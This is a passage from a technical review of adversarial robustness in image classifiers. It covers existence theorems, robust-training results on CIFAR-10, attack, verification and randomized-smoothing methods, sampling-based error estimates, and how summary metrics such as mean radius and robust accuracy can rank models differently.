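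Yang and colleagues also prove a version of the nearest-image rule for all inputs that can occur, not only the collected ones. If such inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest such input has perfect accuracy, and perfect robust accuracy for every limit below r.

However, the gaps were measured only between samples. Yang and colleagues argue that any closer pairs must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets. That is reasonable for average robust accuracy, but rare pairs still matter to someone who needs a guarantee for every input.

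Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, argue that half the distance between classes can overstate how far robustness should extend. Suppose two images of class A are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an image of class B is at (0, 0.5). The B image is 1.12 from each A image, so balls of radius 0.55 around the three do not overlap. But the average of the two A images, at (0, 0), is only 0.5 from the B image and falls inside its ball. A classifier that is robust throughout B's ball has to classify this average of two A images as B, and bend its boundary around that point to do so.

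Kienitz and colleagues therefore measure the L2 distance from each image to the closest weighted average of its neighbours in another class. Their limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.578, which is tighter than half the smallest distance between classes, 1.375. Their limit is also tighter for SVHN, although the paper gives two different sets of figures for that dataset. It is no tighter for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

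This doesn't refute the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Pairing each training image with each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes gives 450,000 combinations, and the closest average is less than 1.375 away in only 132 of them. Kienitz and colleagues looked at these averages and found that most are blurred pictures with no recognizable object. Whether 0.578 is a real limit depends on whether a model should keep the original label for a blur.

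### Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

Concentration theorems work because most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the objection that natural images may all lie in the middle of their region, where the argument doesn't apply. A theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) makes this more exact. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class keeps nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the cube, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions increases. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

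Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more concentrated class. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 1.82 at 64 × 64 and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

With values of λ this large, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about realistic attacks. For seeds at 64 × 64, λ averages 1.82, and the guarantee begins only when the mean squared change per number exceeds λ/π, or 0.58. That corresponds to a typical change of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would destroy the picture. The attacks in the same study typically needed changes between 0.001 and 0.01. The estimates of λ are rough, because each seed class had only 300 photographs, which the researchers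 flipped, rotated and otherwise altered to produce 30,000. Even so, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to cover these attacks.

The boundary was still close. The study attacked 192 networks at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and higher resolution consistently made attacks easier, meaning that they needed a smaller change to each number in the image. The most robust network for seeds was a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. Fooling it on 90% of the images took a typical change per number of about 4 brightness levels out of 255 at the lowest resolution and 1.7 at the highest. The total L2 length of the change grew from about 1.7 to 4.6, because the larger images contain 39 times as many numbers.

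Shafahi and colleagues had shown with enlarged MNIST digits that high dimension alone does not force this result. They replaced each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels and proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as robust per pixel as before. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits grew. For networks trained on adversarial examples, the L2 change needed to fool them doubled when the image width doubled, as the proof predicts for the best classifiers. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to about the same size (3,072 numbers per image for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the digits). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the greater variety of the photographs.

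Recent theory has turned to networks and how they learn. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies concentration arguments to networks with random weights, and cites proofs that adversarial examples also exist for trained two-layer networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough data would identify it, but no algorithm in a broad family can find it efficiently. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is such a problem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the boundary lies close to ordinary inputs because of how geometry and image data interact or because of how the networks are designed.

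### How far training has got

CIFAR-10 is the most closely studied test of how far a trained network can keep its decision boundary from ordinary inputs. Ordinary accuracy on it is close to 100%. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 from about 71% to 73.71% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). They measured it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Their network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and classified 93.68% of unmodified test images correctly.

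They also trained many smaller networks and fitted curves showing how robustness grows with network size, data quantity and data quality. Robustness levels off near 90% on these curves. They estimate that, even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This forecast is fragile because it extends far beyond the data, and it assumes the same kind of network and training throughout.

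To see why the curves level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, tried to classify each one. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were no longer valid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

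Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people would average 90.46% on the full set, assuming they could recognize every image the network got right. This is close to the level at which the curves flatten, but the panel was small and its members had a stake in the result because they belonged to the research team. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them, because these attacks targeted the network.

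The invalid images make up 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Each is within 0.031 of its original, while the nearest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. The distance between photographs in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how far an image can change before people stop seeing the same object.

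## Measuring robustness at a single input

To measure how robust a classifier is at one input, one can search for a nearby input that it gets wrong, prove that there is none within a certain distance, or sample random changes and count the errors. A successful search gives an upper bound on the radius of robustness, and a proof gives a lower bound. Sampling instead estimates a probability of error, which can differ greatly between two inputs with the same radius.

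### Searching for an error

Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so most searches follow the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an input with a known label. For classifiers it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it is 0.4, the loss is 0.92. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe an attack as a search for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

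maximize loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to attempt this when the searcher has access to the network's internals. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L∞ limit of 8/255, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Run the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, which show how fast the loss rises as each number in the image increases.
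4. Move each number in the image by a fixed step, such as 2/255. Move it up if its gradient is positive and down if its gradient is negative.
5. If a number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
6. Stop if the network now gives a wrong answer. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

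Under L2, step 4 moves the whole image a fixed distance along the gradient, and step 5 shortens the total change if it is longer than ε.

For the traffic light (0.7, 0.3), the loss rises as redness falls and greenness rises. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.25, PGD moves to (0.6, 0.4) and then to (0.5, 0.5), where the simple classifier outputs "green". With a limit of 0.15, the second step also reaches (0.5, 0.5), but the projection moves the point back to (0.55, 0.45). Further steps end at the same point, so the attack fails.

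Anyone can check a success by running the model on the altered input. A success proves that the radius is at most the size of the change, which is 0.2 here. Repeating the search with a smaller limit may lower this bound.

A failed search gives no bound on the radius. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current point. If the loss rises gently in one direction and then levels off, PGD can get stuck there even if there is an error in the opposite direction, beyond a dip in the loss. At the traffic light, the search at 0.15 found no error because the true radius is 0.2, but the failed search alone could not establish that there was no error within 0.15.

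An attack on a real network can fail to find an error that exists. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 16/255. The attack failed on 3.1% of the images that the network had classified correctly. AutoAttack, the stronger combination of attacks described in the previous section, found an error for every image.

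### Proving that there is no error

Most exact methods apply to ReLU networks, which compute weighted sums in layers and replace negative results with zero. A unit is "off" if its sum is negative and "on" otherwise. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network's scores are linear functions of the input, and their lowest and highest values are easy to find. Exact verification searches through the possible combinations of states. One version, mixed integer programming, represents each state as a 0-or-1 variable and uses a general-purpose solver.

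Listing every combination is difficult because 50 undecided units can produce up to 2^50, or about 10^15, of them. Bound propagation avoids this by calculating limits on every unit's value, layer by layer.

A network with a single input x shows how this works. Suppose x can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the correct class leads its only rival by

m = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.2),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The network is robust on this range if m is always above zero. The true minimum is 0.1, but the simplest bounds are too loose to prove that m stays positive:

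- **Intervals.** ReLU(x) is at least 0 and ReLU(x + 0.2) is at most 0.7, so m is at least 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. This is too pessimistic, because the first limit applies when x is negative and the second when x is 0.5.
- **Linear bounds.** On this range, ReLU(x) is at least 0.7x and ReLU(x + 0.2) is at most 0.7x + 0.35. The terms in x cancel, so m is at least −0.05.
- **Branching.** Split the range at zero. If x is positive, both units are on and m is exactly 0.1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the second is at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.1. This completes the proof.

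The lower bound for ReLU(x) could have used any slope from 0 to 1 instead of 0.7, but a slope of 1 would have given a worse result of −0.2. The program α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds by gradient ascent and then branches where they are still too loose. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed integer programming. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year's competition.

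An exact method always reaches an answer given enough time. A conservative method, such as bound propagation without branching, may decline to certify an input even if the network is robust there. In practice, exact methods also run out of time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Tools have since improved, but Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

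Proofs are also harder to check than counterexamples. In VNN-COMP, the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. A tool that wrongly reports a proof is therefore penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes a proof only if it exactly satisfies every condition when the organizers run the network in a fixed software environment. A proof with a very small margin may still not hold for the same network on other hardware.

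A certificate and a successful attack together bound the robustness radius from below and above. If a tool proves that the prediction is correct throughout a ball of radius 0.02 around the input, and PGD finds an error at a distance of 0.03, the robustness radius is between 0.02 and 0.03.

### How close attacks come to the exact distance

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's prediction changes anywhere within distance ε of an input. Checking whether a given nearby input changes the prediction is quick, but no known algorithm finds such an input quickly in every case. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, so it is also hard in the worst case.

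Robust training is in a complexity class that researchers generally believe to be harder still. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether any setting of a network's parameters makes it locally robust at even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The defender must find parameters for which every change to the input fails, and even checking a proposed set of parameters means solving the attacker's problem of finding one change that works.

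Marro and Lombardi suggest that this explains why attackers keep breaking new defences. That is plausible, but the theorems concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to represent logical formulas, and networks trained on photographs may be much easier to defend.

The advantage can shift to the defender if the defence runs while the model is in use. Marro and Lombardi propose attacking every incoming input and refusing to classify it if the attack finds an input within ε that has a different prediction. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε away and has a different prediction. Since x is within ε of x′, an exact attack on x′ will find an input with a different prediction, and the system will refuse x′. An attacker who can make larger changes must find a wrongly classified input whose entire ε-ball has the same prediction, which is a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. The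 defence also refuses genuine inputs near the boundary, and its guarantee requires running an exact solver on every input, which is impractical for large networks.

Marro and Lombardi tested how well ordinary attacks estimate the distance to the boundary, using about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine small networks for each dataset and ran seven attacks on each image, including PGD and uniform noise. They then compared the smallest successful change with the exact L∞ distance computed by the solver MIPVerify.

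| Attack settings | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, more thorough | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

With the thorough settings, the error was below 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A straight line relating the attack distance to the exact distance had an average R² above 0.99, so a tester who knew some exact distances could correct the overestimates for the other images. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the thorough attacks and the exact solver together used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

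These results are encouraging for small networks, but they may not carry over to large ones. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. Those with standard training classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases where MIPVerify could not prove that it had found the nearest error, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The attacks may have done worst in those cases if the boundary is unusually complicated there.

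An average error of 2% to 5% doesn't limit the error at any one input. The exact solver does not finish on a large network, so nobody can measure that error there. Marro and Lombardi warn that the results may differ for other data and for models with other defences.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size because it certifies a different classifier. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and returns the class that f is most likely to give. Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns class A for every input within an L2 distance of

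R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary has the same form, but the radius here is a guarantee about g and holds whatever the shape of f's boundary.

The proof asks how much p can fall when the input moves by δ and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues show that p falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, the share of copies in class A is then

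Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, the share drops from 0.99 to 0.91 after a move of 0.5, to 0.63 after a move of 1, and to 0.5 after a move of 1.16. For any other f with the same p at x, the share is at least as high, so g still returns class A. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might have this flat boundary.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. f can misclassify x, or have an adversarial example a tiny distance from it, and still classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly, because the probability of drawing any one exact point is zero. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore has to use g, which runs f on many noisy copies for every prediction. The noise also makes inputs harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers correctly classified 67% of unmodified images with σ = 0.25 and 44% with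 σ = 1.

The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Suppose f gives class A to 990 of 1,000 noisy copies. The true p may be below 0.99, so the tester has to use a lower confidence bound on p. At 95% confidence the bound is 0.983, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.06. At 99.9% confidence the bound is 0.976 and the radius is 0.99. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of runs can overstate the radius, so a tester who certifies 1,000 images could expect up to 50 overstated radii.

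The number of samples also limits the certifiable radius. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per input. Even if the model assigns all of them to the same class, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p is 0.99993, so the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ.

### Sampling random changes

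Random samples can also show directly how often a random change makes the original classifier fail. The tester draws M changes from a chosen distribution, runs the model on each altered input and counts the number of wrong answers, k. The estimated error probability and its standard error are

q̂ = k/M and √(q̂(1 − q̂)/M).

If 100 of 10,000 altered inputs produce errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and the estimated probabilistic robustness is 99%. Han and colleagues found that estimates for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 took about 10,000 samples per image to settle.

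If the model classifies the original input correctly, a single error within the perturbation set proves that an adversarial example exists. If 10,000 samples contain no errors, an adversarial example may still exist, and the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error probability is below about 0.03%.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that sampling is bound to fail for inputs with many features, because exploring the whole area around the input takes too many samples. Han and colleagues correctly point out that the sampling error does not depend on the number of features, since the standard error of the estimate depends only on q and M. Having many features can still cause difficulty indirectly, by making errors rarer under moderate random noise.

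Rare errors make plain sampling very expensive:

| True error probability | Samples needed for a standard error of one tenth of that probability | Errors expected in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 million | 0.01 |

In the last row, a test with 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of finding no errors.

### Estimating rare errors in stages

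Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. They measure how close each altered input is to an error by subtracting the score of the correct class from the highest score of any other class. The result, s, is negative for a correct answer and reaches zero at an error. With 1,000 samples, the method can work like this:

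1. Draw 1,000 random changes and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that only the 100 highest values of s reach, so the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 samples, then copy the remaining ones at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The rules for accepting steps keep the samples consistent with the original distribution, restricted to changes that reach the level.
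5. Set a higher level in the same way and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The final estimate is the product of the probabilities from each stage. If five stages each contribute 0.1, and 300 of the 1,000 samples then have s at or above zero, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million. With 100 small steps per copy at each stage, this takes about 500,000 runs of the network. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would find one or two errors on average.

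If the network has no errors within the perturbation set, the levels never reach zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. This zero is a statistical estimate that the probability is below the threshold, not a certificate. If the method does reach errors, it also produces examples that anyone can check.

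The estimate can still be too low if s is a poor guide to where the errors are. Suppose the only errors lie in a small pocket, and s is very negative all around it. The early stages will probably discard the samples near the pocket and keep others that never lead to an error. PGD has a similar weakness, but multilevel splitting is less prone to it because it starts from many random points.

### Estimating the probability from the shape of the boundary

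Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by treating the boundary near the input as flat. With two classes, this gives the formula Ford and colleagues used. With more classes, there are several boundaries, and adding the probabilities of crossing each one can count the same change twice.

Suppose noise has a 1% chance of crossing the boundary between "cat" and "dog" and a 1% chance of crossing the one between "cat" and "fox". The total error probability is 1% if the two boundaries coincide near the image and 1.99% if they are at right angles. Han and colleagues account for these angles with a multivariate normal distribution, which gives the exact error probability for linear classifiers.

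Han and colleagues offer two ways to approximate a curved boundary by a flat one. The Taylor estimator uses the network's scores and gradients at the original input. It works best for small amounts of noise, because a curved boundary can look very different farther from that input. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages the scores and gradients over several noisy copies of the input, and about five are enough. For boundaries described by quadratic formulas, Han and colleagues prove a smaller upper limit on the MMSE estimator's error than on the Taylor estimator's. Both limits grow with the noise and with the curvature of the boundary.

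For 50 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, plain sampling took almost 20 minutes, the MMSE estimator took six seconds, and the Taylor estimator took two. These times imply that the estimators are about 200 and 600 times faster than plain sampling, but the paper's text reports speed-ups of only 17 and 35 times.

The accuracy tests compared both estimators with plain sampling, using 10,000 samples per image. This is a fair check for errors that occur in a few per cent of cases, but it cannot show whether the estimators are accurate for errors that occur once in a million cases. Testers also cannot compute a standard error for the estimate on a particular image, as they can with plain sampling. The estimators are therefore better suited to finding the most vulnerable images in a large collection than to supporting a claim about very rare failures.

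### Equal distances with different probabilities

The distance to the decision boundary does not determine the probability of error. Scher and Trügler show this with a two-feature classifier whose boundary forms a right angle. Suppose a machine accepts a part only if its length and width both exceed their minimums, and each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. All three parts below are 1 mm from the boundary.

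| Length above minimum | Width above minimum | Decision without measurement error | Probability that measurement error changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 mm | accept | 29% |
| 1 mm | 5 mm | accept | 16% |
| −0.71 mm | −0.71 mm | reject | 6% |

For the first part, an error in either measurement can change the decision. For the second, only an error in length is likely to do so. The decision on the third part changes from "reject" to "accept" only if both errors are large enough and in the right direction. An attacker who can alter the measurements by up to 1.1 mm can change all three decisions, but random error is about five times as likely to change the first decision as the third.

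The probability also depends on the distribution of the changes. If the errors in length have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm, the probability for the second part falls from 16% to 2%. Correlations between errors matter too. Scher and Trügler tested a classifier for iris flowers with uncorrelated errors and with randomly correlated errors of the same total variance, and got different robustness estimates. For a classifier of radar signals with 32 features, the two assumptions gave very similar estimates.

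Sometimes the application provides a suitable distribution. Scher and Trügler trained a network to predict from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport would be below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative versions for each hour, and the differences between them showed how uncertain each variable was and how the uncertainties were related. For many hours, this uncertainty almost never changed the prediction, and a change was never more likely than not. Showing this from the distance to the boundary would also have required information about the size and direction of the likely errors. The test did not measure whether the predictions were correct.

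### When nobody knows the distribution

For most applications, no such data exist, and testers often use Gaussian or uniform noise for convenience. Wang and colleagues propose a more cautious measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, which is the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution in an admissible set. If the true distribution belongs to this set, the model's probabilistic robustness is at least this value.

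If the set of distributions includes every one within the perturbation limit, and an adversarial example exists, then one of the distributions always produces that example. The lowest probability is then zero, as in a worst-case test. To get a useful result between zero and the figure for ordinary noise, the tester has to restrict the set and justify the restriction from knowledge of the application.

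To estimate the measure, Wang and colleagues train a small network that generates random changes from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Training adjusts the mixture to make the classifier fail as often as possible, and a final step keeps every change within the limit. They then draw samples from the learned mixture and count the classifier's correct answers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 16/255, the average probability of a correct answer was 97% under uniform noise, 95% under Gaussian noise and 76% under the learned mixture.

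However, the 76% is not a guaranteed minimum, because the training may miss a worse distribution. The same study provides evidence of this. A mixture that could not vary with the image reduced the probability of a correct answer to 73%. Letting the mixture vary should have produced a result at least as low, because a mixture that may vary can also stay the same, but the result was 84%. The training had therefore missed the lowest value by at least 11 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the true minimum is no higher than the figure this method reports, but the method does not show how much lower it might be.

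## Averaging robustness over many inputs

A test of 1,000 inputs produces 1,000 radii or error probabilities. People who compare models or set a requirement usually want one figure, so they have to summarise the list. The literature uses several summaries, and two of them can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### The common summaries

Suppose a test covers N inputs. For each input x_i, let:

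- r_i be the radius of robustness, which is zero if the model is wrong about x_i;
- d_i be the distance to the nearest change of prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right;
- q_i be the probability that the model answers correctly after a random change.

The sign Σ means a sum over all N inputs.

| Summary | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | (1/N) Σ r_i | average distance to the nearest error |
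| Mean relative perturbation | (1/N) Σ d_i / ‖x_i‖ | average smallest successful change, as a share of the input's own length |
| Minimum radius | smallest r_i | distance to an error at the most vulnerable test input |
| Robust accuracy at ε | share of inputs with r_i > ε | how often the model withstands every change up to ε |
| Adversarial frequency at ε | share of inputs with d_i ≤ ε | how often some change up to ε alters the prediction |
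| Adversarial severity at ε | mean of d_i over inputs with d_i ≤ ε | how small those changes are on average |
| Average certified radius | (1/N) Σ R_i | average radius that randomized smoothing can prove, counting wrong answers as zero |
| Mean probabilistic robustness | (1/N) Σ q_i | average chance of a correct answer after a random change |

*DeepFool* (2015) introduced mean relative perturbation along with an attack. It reports that a change with a thousandth of the image's L2 length was enough to fool the leading networks of the time. A mid-grey image in the CIFAR-10 format has an L2 length of 27.7, so a thousandth is 0.028. Dividing by the image's length helps when images differ in size, but it makes the figure depend on brightness, because a dark image has a smaller length than a bright one.

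*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) proposed adversarial frequency and severity. Severity averages only the distances below ε because, once a model withstands every change that matters, any further distance is irrelevant. The name "severity" is confusing because a smaller value is worse, and also because *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses it for the average distance over all inputs.

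The probabilistic measure, like the radius, has two versions. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) follows Webb and colleagues in comparing the prediction after a random change with the model's original prediction. The version in the table compares the prediction after the change with the true label.

Errors in the individual measurements carry over into every summary. Attacks can only overestimate a radius, so they make mean radius and robust accuracy look too high and adversarial frequency too low. Certificates err in the opposite direction. The error from an attack can be large. Bastani and colleagues estimated the adversarial frequency of one digit classifier at 1.3% with an existing search and at 7.2% with their own.

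### The summaries on five points

The one-feature classifier from earlier sections has training points at 0.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The table compares its original boundary at 0.6946 with the alternative at 0.55. Both boundaries label all five points correctly.

| Summary | Boundary at 0.6946 | Boundary at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Minimum radius | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 80% | 100% |
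| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| Adversarial frequency at ε = 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 0.1 | 0.005 | undefined |
| Mean probabilistic robustness, uniform changes up to 0.1 | 91% | 100% |

The classifier whose boundary almost touches one of its own training points scores better on mean radius. Moving the boundary from 0.6946 to 0.55 reduces the radius of each of the three points in class 0 by 0.145 and increases the radius of each of the two in class 1 by the same amount, so the average falls. Among boundaries that classify all five points correctly, the mean radius grows as the boundary approaches 0.7. On an unbalanced test set, moving the boundary closer to the rarer class therefore increases the mean radius.

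Mean relative perturbation is undefined for both classifiers, because one of the inputs is 0.0 and has no length to divide by.

The average certified radius also depends on the number of samples per input. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.1, the boundary would stay at 0.6946, and with exact probabilities the average would again be 0.34. With 100,000 samples per input, no certified radius can exceed 3.8σ, or 0.38. This limit reduces the two largest radii, so the average is at most 0.27.

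### Two models that change places

Suppose a tester measures the robustness radii of two models on ten inputs each. Model A has nine radii of 0.1 and one of 3.0, and model B has ten radii of 0.3. All twenty predictions are correct.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 0.39 | 0.30 | A |
| Minimum radius | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | equal |
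| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | 10% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 10% | 0% | A |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B |

All of these figures are correct. They differ because each uses a different part of the information in a graph of robust accuracy against ε. Model A's curve stays at 100% up to 0.1, then drops to 10% until 3.0. Model B's curve stays at 100% up to 0.3, then drops to zero. The curves cross at 0.3, so Model B has higher robust accuracy when ε is between 0.1 and 0.3, and Model A does when ε is between 0.3 and 3.0.

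The mean radius equals the area under this curve:

- A: 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.39
- B: 1 × 0.3 = 0.30

About three quarters of A's area lies at distances above 0.1 and comes from a single input. If changes larger than 0.5 would alter the true label, much of that area is meaningless. Capping every radius at 0.5 reduces A's mean to 0.14 and leaves B's at 0.30.

If nobody can change an input by more than 0.25, B is clearly the better choice. If changes of 0.5 are possible, A is robust on one more input in ten than B, but that is unlikely to make A good enough to use.

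Bastani and colleagues found a similar disagreement between frequency and severity in a real network, the small digit classifier LeNet. With an L∞ limit of 20 brightness levels out of 255, their search changed the prediction for 7.15% of the test images, at an average distance of 12.4 levels. They then trained the network further on the examples that the search found in the training set. After two rounds, the frequency had improved to 5.03%, but the severity had worsened because the average distance had fallen to 11.7 levels.

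This can happen without any image becoming more vulnerable. When training moves an image from just inside the limit to just outside it, the severity average no longer includes that image but still includes the closer ones. Bastani and colleagues recommend using frequency as the main measure and severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. Severity is helpful for their CIFAR-10 network, where further training reduced the frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6% but raised the average distance from 2.8 to 3.9 levels.

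### Dependence on the chosen inputs

Ambiguous inputs usually have smaller radii than typical ones, so the average radius depends on how many of each the test set contains. Giraudon and colleagues compared radii on 100 randomly chosen images for each of two networks, splitting the images by loss into an easier half and a harder half. The mean radius was about 2.2 times as large on the easier half for a digit classifier and 2.6 times as large for a CIFAR-10 network.

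The minimum radius is even more sensitive, because it depends on one input. Adding inputs to a test can lower it but never raise it. It is also zero for every model that misclassifies any test input, so it is useless for comparing most image classifiers.

Giraudon and colleagues propose a score that adjusts for difficulty. It starts from binary logistic regression, a two-class method with a straight boundary. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, let g = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. In logistic regression, g grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If it grows by b per unit of distance, a correctly classified input has the radius

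r = g/b.

Both r and g are larger for easy inputs than for hard ones, but r/g is 1/b for both kinds of input. The proposed score is the average of r_i/g_i over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. For binary logistic regression, this score equals the accuracy divided by b, so the choice of inputs affects it only through the accuracy.

One version of the traffic light classifier has a confidence in "red" of 1/(1 + e^(−(redness − greenness))). The light (0.7, 0.3) has an L2 radius of 0.283 and log-odds of 0.4, and the light (0.52, 0.48) has a radius of 0.0283 and log-odds of 0.04. The ratio of radius to log-odds is 0.71 for both, although the first light is ten times as far from the boundary.

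The relation is approximate on real networks, but the score varied much less than the mean radius. The score differed between the two halves of the test images by a factor of about 1.2 for the digit classifier and 1.3 for the CIFAR-10 network.

However, the score also depends on how confident the model is. If the traffic light classifier's confidence rises ten times as steeply, every log-odds value is ten times as large and the score falls from 0.71 to 0.071, although the boundary and all the radii stay the same. Giraudon and colleagues require that if two models are equally accurate and one has all its correctly classified inputs farther from the boundary, a good score never ranks that model lower. Their score can break this rule, because a model with slightly larger radii but much steeper confidence would score lower.

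With three or more classes, a model can also classify an input correctly while giving the correct class a probability below one half. The log-odds are then negative, so the input lowers the score even though its radius is positive. When the probability is just above one half, the log-odds are close to zero, and one image can dominate the average.

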